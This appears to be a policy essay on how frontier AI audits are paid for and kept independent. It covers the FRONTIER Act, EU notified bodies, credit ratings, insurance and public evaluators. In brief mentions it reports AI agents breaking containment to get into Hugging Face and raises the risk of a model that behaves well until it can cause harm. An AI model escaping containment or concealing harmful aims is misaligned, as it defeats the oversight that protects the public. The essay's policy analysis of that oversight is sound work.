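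Auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards. In January 2026, evaluators had no agreed criteria for judging the models themselves, but the long delay before the first audits gives them time to write some.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. RINA, by contrast, kept its report on the Karachi factory from the victims of the fire. Outsiders can also use published reports to compare auditors, though five developers would produce only five reports a year, far too few for statistics like Isman's.

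If a developer violates the law, including by failing to get the audit, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Levi and colleagues describe no penalty for an auditor that writes a lenient report, and no limit on the other services it may sell to the developer.

Developers have also been advised to consider a trial audit before 2028, to find and fix problems early. This is sensible, but trial audits would also let a developer try several auditors in private and hire the most lenient one for the official audit.

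### California's failed bill and Connecticut's pilot

In 2025, California considered a voluntary scheme in SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that failed. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries or damage caused by their models.

As introduced, the bill would have revoked a certifier's approval if a model it had certified caused significant harm. That would have given certifiers a reason to be careful, but only a weak one if serious harm was rare. It could also have punished a careful certifier for bad luck.

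Connecticut's pilot of licensed verification allows up to five verifiers from July 2027. The cap limits how far developers can shop around, but even with two verifiers, they could choose the more lenient one if they knew which it was. The pilot could also provide evidence that nobody yet has for AI. Having two verifiers examine the same system separately would give the state a back-check like Gujarat's.

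### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. They want a single national standard for audits and reporting "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Act could therefore displace the audits that Illinois has ordered. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

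The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two separate checks. One is an annual compliance audit of "large" developers, which over three years have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor needs no licence and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its own published safety framework, as in Illinois.

"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the government. The IVO judges whether the safety framework is adequate and whether the developer manages its risks well enough in practice. It also assesses models that the developer uses only internally, and it must report at least every six months.

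An IVO can therefore object to a weak framework, whereas a compliance auditor can only check whether the developer follows it. But the bill's test of adequacy is loose. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An IVO that wanted to please a developer could approve its safeguards by valuing the benefits generously, without hiding any faults.

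The rules on money are stricter for the compliance audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The second rule, like the flat fee that Underwriters Laboratories once charged, prevents a developer from paying extra for a clean report. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. The bill doesn't define "financial interest". If the term covers only ownership, an auditor could sell the developer other services.

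The bill has no matching rule on how developers pay IVOs. It leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to regulations that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to write within 180 days. IVOs would have to report their sources of funding, and the Under Secretary could license only those that had demonstrated their "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". Taken literally, that would exclude every IVO that depends on developers' fees, so the Under Secretary would have to decide how much dependence to allow.

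### Access and reports

Embedded assessors currently study models on terms the developer has agreed to. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a legal right of access to the unredacted records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The developer could impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect its trade secrets and confidential business information. An IVO would no longer have to stay on good terms with a developer to see the evidence during an assessment, although it would still want the developer to hire it for the next one.

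The bill also makes it harder to hide an assessment's narrow scope. The report must describe any material limit on what the IVO could examine, and a senior person at the IVO must certify that the report omits nothing material. Readers would then know what a narrow assessment left out, though these requirements would not widen it.

Each report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't get a harsh finding in the final version softened before the government reads it. The bill doesn't prohibit the developer from arguing with the IVO about a draft, however. Officials might want to see such drafts, because a change between a draft and the final report could be one of the few visible signs of leniency.

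The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will correct any faults, and the IVO has another seven to say whether it considers the response adequate. If the IVO believes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's use or development. As with reports to Gujarat's pollution board, a truthful report may change little unless the Secretary is willing to act on it.

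The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact only what is reasonably necessary to protect specified interests, such as trade secrets and national security, and must explain the redactions in the public version. The attorney general or a participating state attorney general can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad. METR had no such appeal when Anthropic removed most of its best evidence from the October report. The Under Secretary could also read the full text, so at least one outsider could check whether the evidence supported the IVO's conclusions.

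### What a lenient verifier could lose

To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan of its tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding that the IVO had failed to follow its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, had lost its independence, or was using obsolete methods. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it on finding that models the IVO had verified were not safe enough. Test results or a near miss could be enough for that finding.

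An IVO can keep its licence after such a failure if it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make them. This gives verifiers a good reason to put bad news in writing, but also a reason to list every problem they can think of, which could make the serious warnings harder to find. The exception limits that tactic somewhat by requiring that the recommended corrections were good enough to solve the problem.

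The threat of revocation deters leniency only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose an IVO has two equally valuable clients, and an honest report on one of them would raise the chance of losing that client by 20 percentage points. The IVO would lose an expected 10% of its business by being honest (0.20 × 50%) and all of it if its license were revoked. Leniency would therefore be more profitable if it carried a less than 10% chance of revocation. With 20 equally valuable clients, that threshold would be only 1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a market with very few developers needs unusually vigilant officials.

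The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and the wording appears to allow the Under Secretary to direct a particular IVO to do it. Having a different IVO repeat the work would be a back-check. But Gujarat's auditors knew that back-checks were coming, whereas the Under Secretary could go years without ordering any.

Officials may also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence. If there were only three IVOs and one lost its licence, the other two might lack the staff to take over its clients. The FSC's accreditor could suspend large certifiers because others could do their work. Licensing more IVOs would make revocation easier but give developers more verifiers to choose from.

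Lawsuits would add almost no pressure. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. It would therefore not be liable for carelessness, or for property damage even if it had been dishonest. The plaintiff would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", under a definition taken from the federal law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and medicines.

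Without some protection from liability, the best-qualified organisations might refuse to take part. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident, and few verifiers could survive a claim of that size or find an insurer to cover it. Congress could provide that protection by capping an IVO's liability instead of removing it almost entirely. The section on IVOs forbids them to knowingly misrepresent anything material, but its fines apply only to developers, so a dishonest IVO would mainly risk losing its licence.

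The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are of the AI industry. India's national auditor plays a similar role and exposed serious weaknesses in Gujarat's audits. The GAO might have few assessments to examine for its first report, because the report would be due a year after the bill became law, while developers would have until a year after the first suitable licence to retain an IVO. The GAO also wouldn't have to assess how accurate the IVOs' reports are, which would require someone to repeat some of their work.

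### The case for licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, Dean Ball and Fathom support private verification, and the FRONTIER Act shows how it might work. Each independent verification organisation (IVO) would propose its own tests and explain how it would update them, so Congress would not have to list the right ones. An IVO that fell behind would lose its licence. Private organisations may also find it easier than a government department to pay enough to attract people from AI companies.

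A licence also gives the government some control over the auditor. Under the Accord, a company can hire anyone, and nobody can disqualify an auditor for doing the job badly. Licensing would give an official the role that an accreditor has in forestry, with a legal right to see the full report.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would hire the organisations that assess them. This is really an objection to letting developers choose their verifier, because the government could license private verifiers and assign one to each developer, as Gujarat's reform did with private audit firms. Those who want developers to choose need to justify that specifically.

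There are some arguments for letting developers choose their own IVO. An IVO that stays with one developer learns how its systems work, and a developer may speak more freely to people it trusts. But a neutral official could appoint an IVO for several years, which would give it time to learn the systems, and the bill already requires developers to open their records. The Rainforest Alliance objected that assigning forest certifiers went against the spirit of a voluntary scheme, but that objection does not apply to a compulsory one. Developers also could not avoid an assigned IVO by switching to an easier label, the way forest companies can move to PEFC.

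The more fundamental objection is that such a small industry may not need a market of verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, considered a different proposal that also relied on private assessors. It argued that with roughly five frontier developers, assessment by the government "could be faster and more independent" than building a new private industry (Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026)). If five developers each needed a report every six months, there would be only ten routine reports a year, too few for much competition among verifiers.

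Government assessors also have weaknesses. According to the same analysis, the proposal's government tests would not bind developers if the agency lacked staff, because a developer could release its model once the deadline had passed. An agency may also soften its findings if its political leaders want the industry to grow. A mixed system could reduce both problems by having private IVOs do most of the assessments, while officials choose the IVO for each one and repeat a sample themselves.

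### Notified bodies and the PIP breast implants

For decades, the EU has required manufacturers to have many medical devices, lifts and other risky products assessed by a notified body before selling them. Notified bodies are certifiers, mostly private companies, that a national government has judged competent. The manufacturer normally chooses one and pays its fees.

The best-known failure of this system involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants. The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, the German firm later accused of a deficient audit at Rana Plaza. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. France's medical regulator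 exposed the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

PIP hid the industrial silicone when inspectors came, and TÜV Rheinland maintained that it too was a victim of the fraud. Purchase records could have revealed that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. The case shows that an inspector can follow a recognised procedure for ten years and still miss the most important problem, though it doesn't prove that the inspectors went easy on PIP to keep its business.

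Victims then found it hard to hold the inspector responsible. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left compensation to national law. French courts disagreed for years before an appeal court in Paris held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would generally prevent such claims against an IVO for a catastrophe.

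The EU responded with stricter rules for inspections and closer supervision of notified bodies. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires these bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused. These rules address hidden evidence and shopping for an easy inspector, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays its inspector.

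Fewer notified bodies qualified under the new regulation's stricter supervision. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers several more years to comply, partly because the remaining bodies could not handle the work in time. American officials would face similar pressure if they had licensed only a few IVOs as a deadline approached.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, extends the notified-body system to AI in products that already need outside inspection, such as many medical devices, and to some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. For a biometric system, the company can avoid the notified body by fully following recognised EU standards. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place. Most other "high-risk" uses, including software that screens job applicants, need only the company's own assessment.

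Notified bodies under the act may not help design the systems they assess or sell consultancy that conflicts with their independence. They must also tell one another when they refuse or withdraw an approval, so a company that fails with one can't hide this from the next. This limits shopping around, but a company can still start with the body reputed to be the most lenient.

These rules are not yet in force for most high-risk systems. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometrics, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

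Frontier models come under a separate part of the act, which does not use notified bodies. Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to have independent external evaluators assess their riskiest models, but the developers choose the evaluators. They can also skip the external evaluation if they search properly and find nobody qualified. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer doesn't choose those experts, so they can write a harsh report without losing a client.

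## Ways of paying for AI evaluation that might keep it independent

Most of the new AI rules let developers choose and pay their own evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed several alternatives, including payment by insurers, regulators and large customers. They recommended none of them because there was so little evidence on how well each would work, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of the year. A government or industry body could let developers keep paying but add safeguards, set up a central pool, require insurance, use public money, rely on donors, or charge the people who use the results. Nobody has yet measured how any of these options affects how lenient AI evaluators are, so the evidence comes from other industries.

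### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, sold their ratings to investors for decades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Between those years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while depending on different customers.

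*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Moody's charged issuers throughout. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. Once issuers paid, S&P's ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit quality, where S&P had most to gain by pleasing the issuer.

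Comparing two ratings of the same bond avoids a problem in the study of factory audits, where factories that paid for their own audits may have differed from the others. The comparison doesn't show which rating was more accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. But if S&P had only been correcting a general harshness, its ratings of bonds with small fees should have risen too.

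The result is some of the best evidence that payment matters even to an agency with a valuable reputation. In Gujarat, by contrast, payment changed at the same time as assignment and back-checks.

### Client payment with safeguards

The least disruptive reform would let developers keep paying their evaluators, under rules borrowed from financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues would forbid fees that depend on the audit's result and restrict the other services an auditor can sell to its clients. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for an auditor that accepts less access or weaker rights to publish.

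Some of these rules are hard to apply to AI. Many of the best-qualified people own shares in frontier developers, and private company shares are hard to sell quickly. The paper therefore proposes barring only lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit and requiring everyone else to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.

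Limits on revenue from a single client are harder still. An evaluator with five equal clients and no other income earns 20% from each, which is above the usual benchmarks of 10% and 15%. To meet the 15% limit, it would have to earn at least a quarter of its revenue elsewhere, and to meet the 10% limit, at least half. That revenue could come from smaller AI companies or from other kinds of work. A large consulting firm such as Accenture would easily meet both limits, despite its other business with the same developers.

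Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron and other accounting scandals to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Such a body would make leniency riskier, because lenient auditors would be more likely to be exposed and would lose more if they were.

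There is evidence that opening auditors to inspection can improve their work even when clients still choose and pay them. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not because their countries refused access. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

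The PCAOB's recent history also shows that such a body needs political support. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* describes a 2025 fight over whether to dismantle it. The Accountant reported that a House committee's draft bill would have transferred the board's work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within a year.

The board survived, and has approved a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). But in June 2026 it proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was planning to close the office that represents investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Each change would remove a source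 of pressure on the board to be strict, though neither proves that its inspections have become lenient.

Safeguards need no new source of money for the audits themselves, so developers and evaluators could adopt many of them immediately. However, a developer could still replace an auditor for being strict.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes taking the choice of auditor away from developers. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, fund them from industry fees and assign them to companies. The Gujarat trial also combined payment from a central pool with neutral assignment.

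*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. It estimates that each would pay $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. If five companies each spent $60 billion a year, the fund would receive $150 million.

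An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose the assessors, who would have to rotate between companies. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. This is practical, but it could let developers influence the first rules on who qualifies as an assessor. The fund would also grow as companies spent more on AI, much as Fairtrade International's income grows with the brands' sales.

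The clearinghouse's fees would be "opt-in". If a company could leave after a harsh report, its auditor would again have a reason to be lenient. A law could stop companies from leaving by requiring an annual audit, as Illinois will, and accepting only auditors assigned by the clearinghouse.

### The rating board that Congress almost created

American senators tried to introduce neutral assignment for credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had given top ratings to many securities built from risky mortgages, and investors lost heavily when borrowers defaulted. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment from Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. It would have created a board, with a majority representing investors, to choose the agency that first rated each of these complex securities. Issuers would still have paid for that rating, but they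 could no longer have picked the agency they expected to be most favorable.

The House and Senate dropped the board when they negotiated the final version of the law. Instead, they told the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC did not create an assignment system afterward.

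Critics had warned that investors might take an assigned rating as a government endorsement, and that agencies guaranteed a share of the work would have less reason to improve. They also doubted that a board could fairly judge which agencies were most accurate. Supporters could answer that investors already trusted the ratings too much and that competition for issuers had rewarded the wrong kind of improvement. The SEC had no firm duty to act, which probably mattered as much as the arguments because it could leave the question open while memories of the crisis faded.

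This history therefore shows how an assignment system can fail politically, but not how well one works. An AI clearinghouse would face the same objections and would find it harder to judge evaluators' accuracy. Enough bonds default that rating agencies can be compared over time, but a catastrophe might never expose a lenient AI evaluator's mistake. Random assignment avoids part of this difficulty because nobody has to rank the evaluators.

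### Five clients, with and without a pool

The leniency condition shows what a pool could achieve and how it might fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator has five clients, each worth $10 million to it over the coming years. An honest report would raise the chance of losing one client by 20 percentage points. A lenient report would have a 3% chance of being exposed, and exposure would destroy the whole $50 million business.

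| Arrangement | Extra risk from an honest report | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client payment | 20% chance of losing one client ($10 million) | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| Pool with neutral assignment and guaranteed access | None | $0 | $1.5 million |
| Pool, but the developer can shut the evaluator out | 20% chance of losing one assignment ($10 million) | $2 million | $1.5 million |
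| Pool run by a body that wants good news | 4% chance of losing all five assignments ($50 million) | $2 million | $1.5 million |

When the developer pays the evaluator, the evaluator can expect to be $500,000 better off by being lenient. Paying evaluators from a pool removes that temptation if the developer has no other way to retaliate. Back-checks that raised the chance of exposure above 4% would also remove it, even if developers kept paying.

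In the third row the pool achieves nothing, because the developer can punish the evaluator by withholding access instead of fees. The example assumes the pool has no other developer to send the evaluator to, which is plausible in such a small industry. A legal right of access, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would remove most of this threat. Without one, evaluators could follow a rule that Brundage and colleagues take from financial auditing, and draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. A developer would then gain less by hiding something, but it could still be slow or unhelpful in ways that are hard to prove.

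Scarce expertise is a separate problem. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. If only one or two groups can properly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, a clearinghouse has little choice of evaluator.

Developers also hire from the same small group of people who are qualified to be evaluators. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, notes that they often lure qualified people away with lucrative offers. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to go easy on it, whoever pays for the audit. Requiring evaluators to wait a long time before joining a developer would weaken that incentive but might discourage people from becoming evaluators. A well-funded pool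 could help by paying them higher salaries.

The last row shows a danger of using a pool. A single assigning body can take away all of an evaluator's income, whereas each of five clients can take away only a fifth, so even a small chance of offending that body matters as much as a large chance of offending one client. Officials might want mild reports because they hope to attract investment or win a technological race with another country.

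The Federation of American Scientists says in a memo that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and partly for that reason it proposes private auditors under federal oversight. But the government would still oversee the body that accredits and assigns those auditors. Where several auditors were qualified, a clearinghouse could use software to choose among them at random, as Gujarat did, but whoever controlled accreditation could still exclude a strict one.

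### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Whether a client or a pool pays the evaluator, the evaluator seldom bears the cost of harm it fails to predict. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants an insurer to bear that cost. In the AI Frontiers essay against letting developers hire their own evaluators, he proposes that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would either assess the developer or hire an independent firm to do so. It would lose money on claims if it set the premium too low and lose the customer if it charged too much.

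The government would decide how much cover each developer needed and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil argues that neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe. Developers would still choose their insurer, but an insurer that ignored risks to win business would have to pay for many of the resulting losses.

Weil's evidence comes from the history of insurance. Fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. American car insurers fund an institute that rates car safety. According to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains more from fireproofing than any single homeowner does, because it also benefits when a fire doesn't spread. An insurer that covered several AI developers might likewise invest in safety research that no single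 developer would pay for. The post's author works for an AI insurer, which would profit from an insurance requirement.

The losses in these examples are common enough for insurers to learn from. Insurers have been wary of AI so far. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer called the technology too much of a "black box".

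CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature. Insurers learned to price the risk but did little to reduce it, and they never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security.

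Weil answers that insurers covered satellites before they had any record of satellite losses. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure, which would give developers a reason to let evaluators look more closely. This is a good argument for ordinary harms if insurers are willing to offer cover. If they are not, lawmakers would have to stop developers from operating or lower the required amount of cover, and the industry would press them to lower it.

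### Can insurers price a catastrophe?

Very rare and very large losses are a more basic problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and that its policy pays at most $5 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $5 million of it. A safeguard that cost $10 million a year and halved the risk would prevent an average of $500 million of damage a year but save the insurer only $2.5 million, so the insurer would have little financial reason to insist on it.

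Weil accepts that for such extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. His main reply is that the same precautions often prevent both small and large losses. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got past weak containment, which could also contribute to a much worse accident. An insurer that demanded better containment to avoid ordinary claims would also make the worse accident less likely. The overlap is smaller for a danger that gives no early warning, such as a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious harm.

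Several proposals would put more money behind the largest risks:

- Weil suggests that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that sharing liability would encourage developers to monitor one another and exchange safety technology.
- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn a high return but lose money if a defined disaster happens.
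- Trout (2024) would make developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on its risk, to cover disasters that private insurers can't.

All of these proposals still need someone to estimate the risk. If the government sets Trout's fee or covers losses above a limit, it needs expert evaluators of its own. Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Mandatory insurance could therefore fund strict evaluation of common harms, but it would not replace public evaluators for catastrophic ones.

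### Public evaluators

A government institute funded by taxes doesn't lose income when a developer dislikes its report. Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, making it larger than METR or Apollo Research. Governments can also bring classified intelligence and weapons expertise to an evaluation.

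The Institute for Security and Technology says the American government still lacks other things it needs, including guaranteed access to models, up-to-date testing methods and enough people who have built frontier AI. OpenAI has proposed that the government's testing centre develop its methods together with the companies it tests. That would provide the methods quickly, but it could let developers shape the tests. The Institute warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical knowledge. An evaluator funded by taxpayers has no fee to lose, but developers could still capture it in this way.

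Politicians can also interfere. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reported in November that a US government testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, had already complained that the White House was putting AI testing in a "black box", which defeated the testing's purpose of building public trust. Without published reports, outsiders can't tell whether a public evaluator is strict, lenient or inactive.

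A compulsory levy on developers would give a public evaluator steadier funding than an annual budget decision by politicians. The PCAOB works roughly this way. It collects most of its money from listed companies and brokers, which can't withhold payment if they dislike an inspection. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could greatly expand AI auditing. But a levy doesn't determine who runs the evaluator, and the attempt to abolish the PCAOB shows that steady funding is only partial protection.

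Having two governments evaluate the same model would help more. British and American institutes have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. If each published its results separately, a mild report from one would stand out against the other's, unless both governments wanted favorable results.

### Philanthropy and the donors' own interests

Donors already pay for much of the independent evaluation of frontier AI, and they can support work that no company wants to buy. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient. METR's recent fundraising suggests that a well-known evaluator can raise a lot of money. A less famous one may struggle, and donors can lose interest.

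Donors can also have a stake in the results. Miles Brundage's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), promotes outside audits but doesn't carry them out. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, according to Kahn. Its donors included Fathom, which campaigns for licensed private verifiers, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would gain if more companies had to be audited. Current and former employees of frontier developers, though not executives, also gave money. Brundage described them as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, but they may also own shares that would lose value after a damaging audit.

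Some of the largest donors have invested in the industry. The foundation Coefficient Giving, which has supported both AVERI and Epoch AI, gets much of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic in 2021. These ties don't show that the foundation has influenced any finding, and a donor who wanted to protect an investment would have little reason to fund critics of the industry. But an investor in one developer could also benefit from harsh reports on its rivals, so an evaluator that depends on such a donor could face pressure to be lenient with that developer or harsh on its rivals.

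Shared beliefs can cause distrust even without a financial interest. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct money to where it does the most good and often regard advanced AI as a grave danger. These critics worry that the evaluators will be too strict, not too lenient. An evaluator can answer them by publishing its methods and evidence, and by finding donors who disagree with one another. It could also limit the share of its budget that comes from any one donor, just as an auditor limits its dependence on one client.

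### Charging the people who rely on the results

Businesses that build their products on an AI model would lose money if it failed or leaked their data, so they have a good reason to want strict tests. Brundage told Kahn that large customers, and investors in AI companies, might start to demand audits. If they left the developer to arrange the audit, the developer would still be paying its own evaluator. To change the evaluator's incentive, they would have to choose the evaluator and pay it themselves.

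Credit ratings show why it is hard to keep users paying for evaluations. When investors paid for ratings, they could share them with others who had not paid. One common explanation for why rating agencies began charging issuers instead is that cheap photocopying made this sharing much easier. AI evaluations would have the same problem. If a bank paid for a thorough test and the evaluator published it, every other bank could use the result for free. If the bank kept the report private, the public would not learn the results.

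Buyers can avoid this by paying together, as the clothing brands did under the Bangladesh Accord, but the brands agreed to that only after Rana Plaza collapsed. A government could act sooner because it buys so much on its own. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public bodies include audits in their purchasing rules, especially for AI used in health and defence. A ministry could then hire the evaluator before signing a contract and publish any findings that were not secret, although officials who had already decided to buy the model might not welcome unfavourable ones.

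Even buyers who want strict tests would not pay for all the tests the public needs. Weil observes that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who neither make nor use the models. A bank would gladly pay to learn whether a model invents figures or exposes customers' accounts, but it has much less reason to pay to learn whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon.
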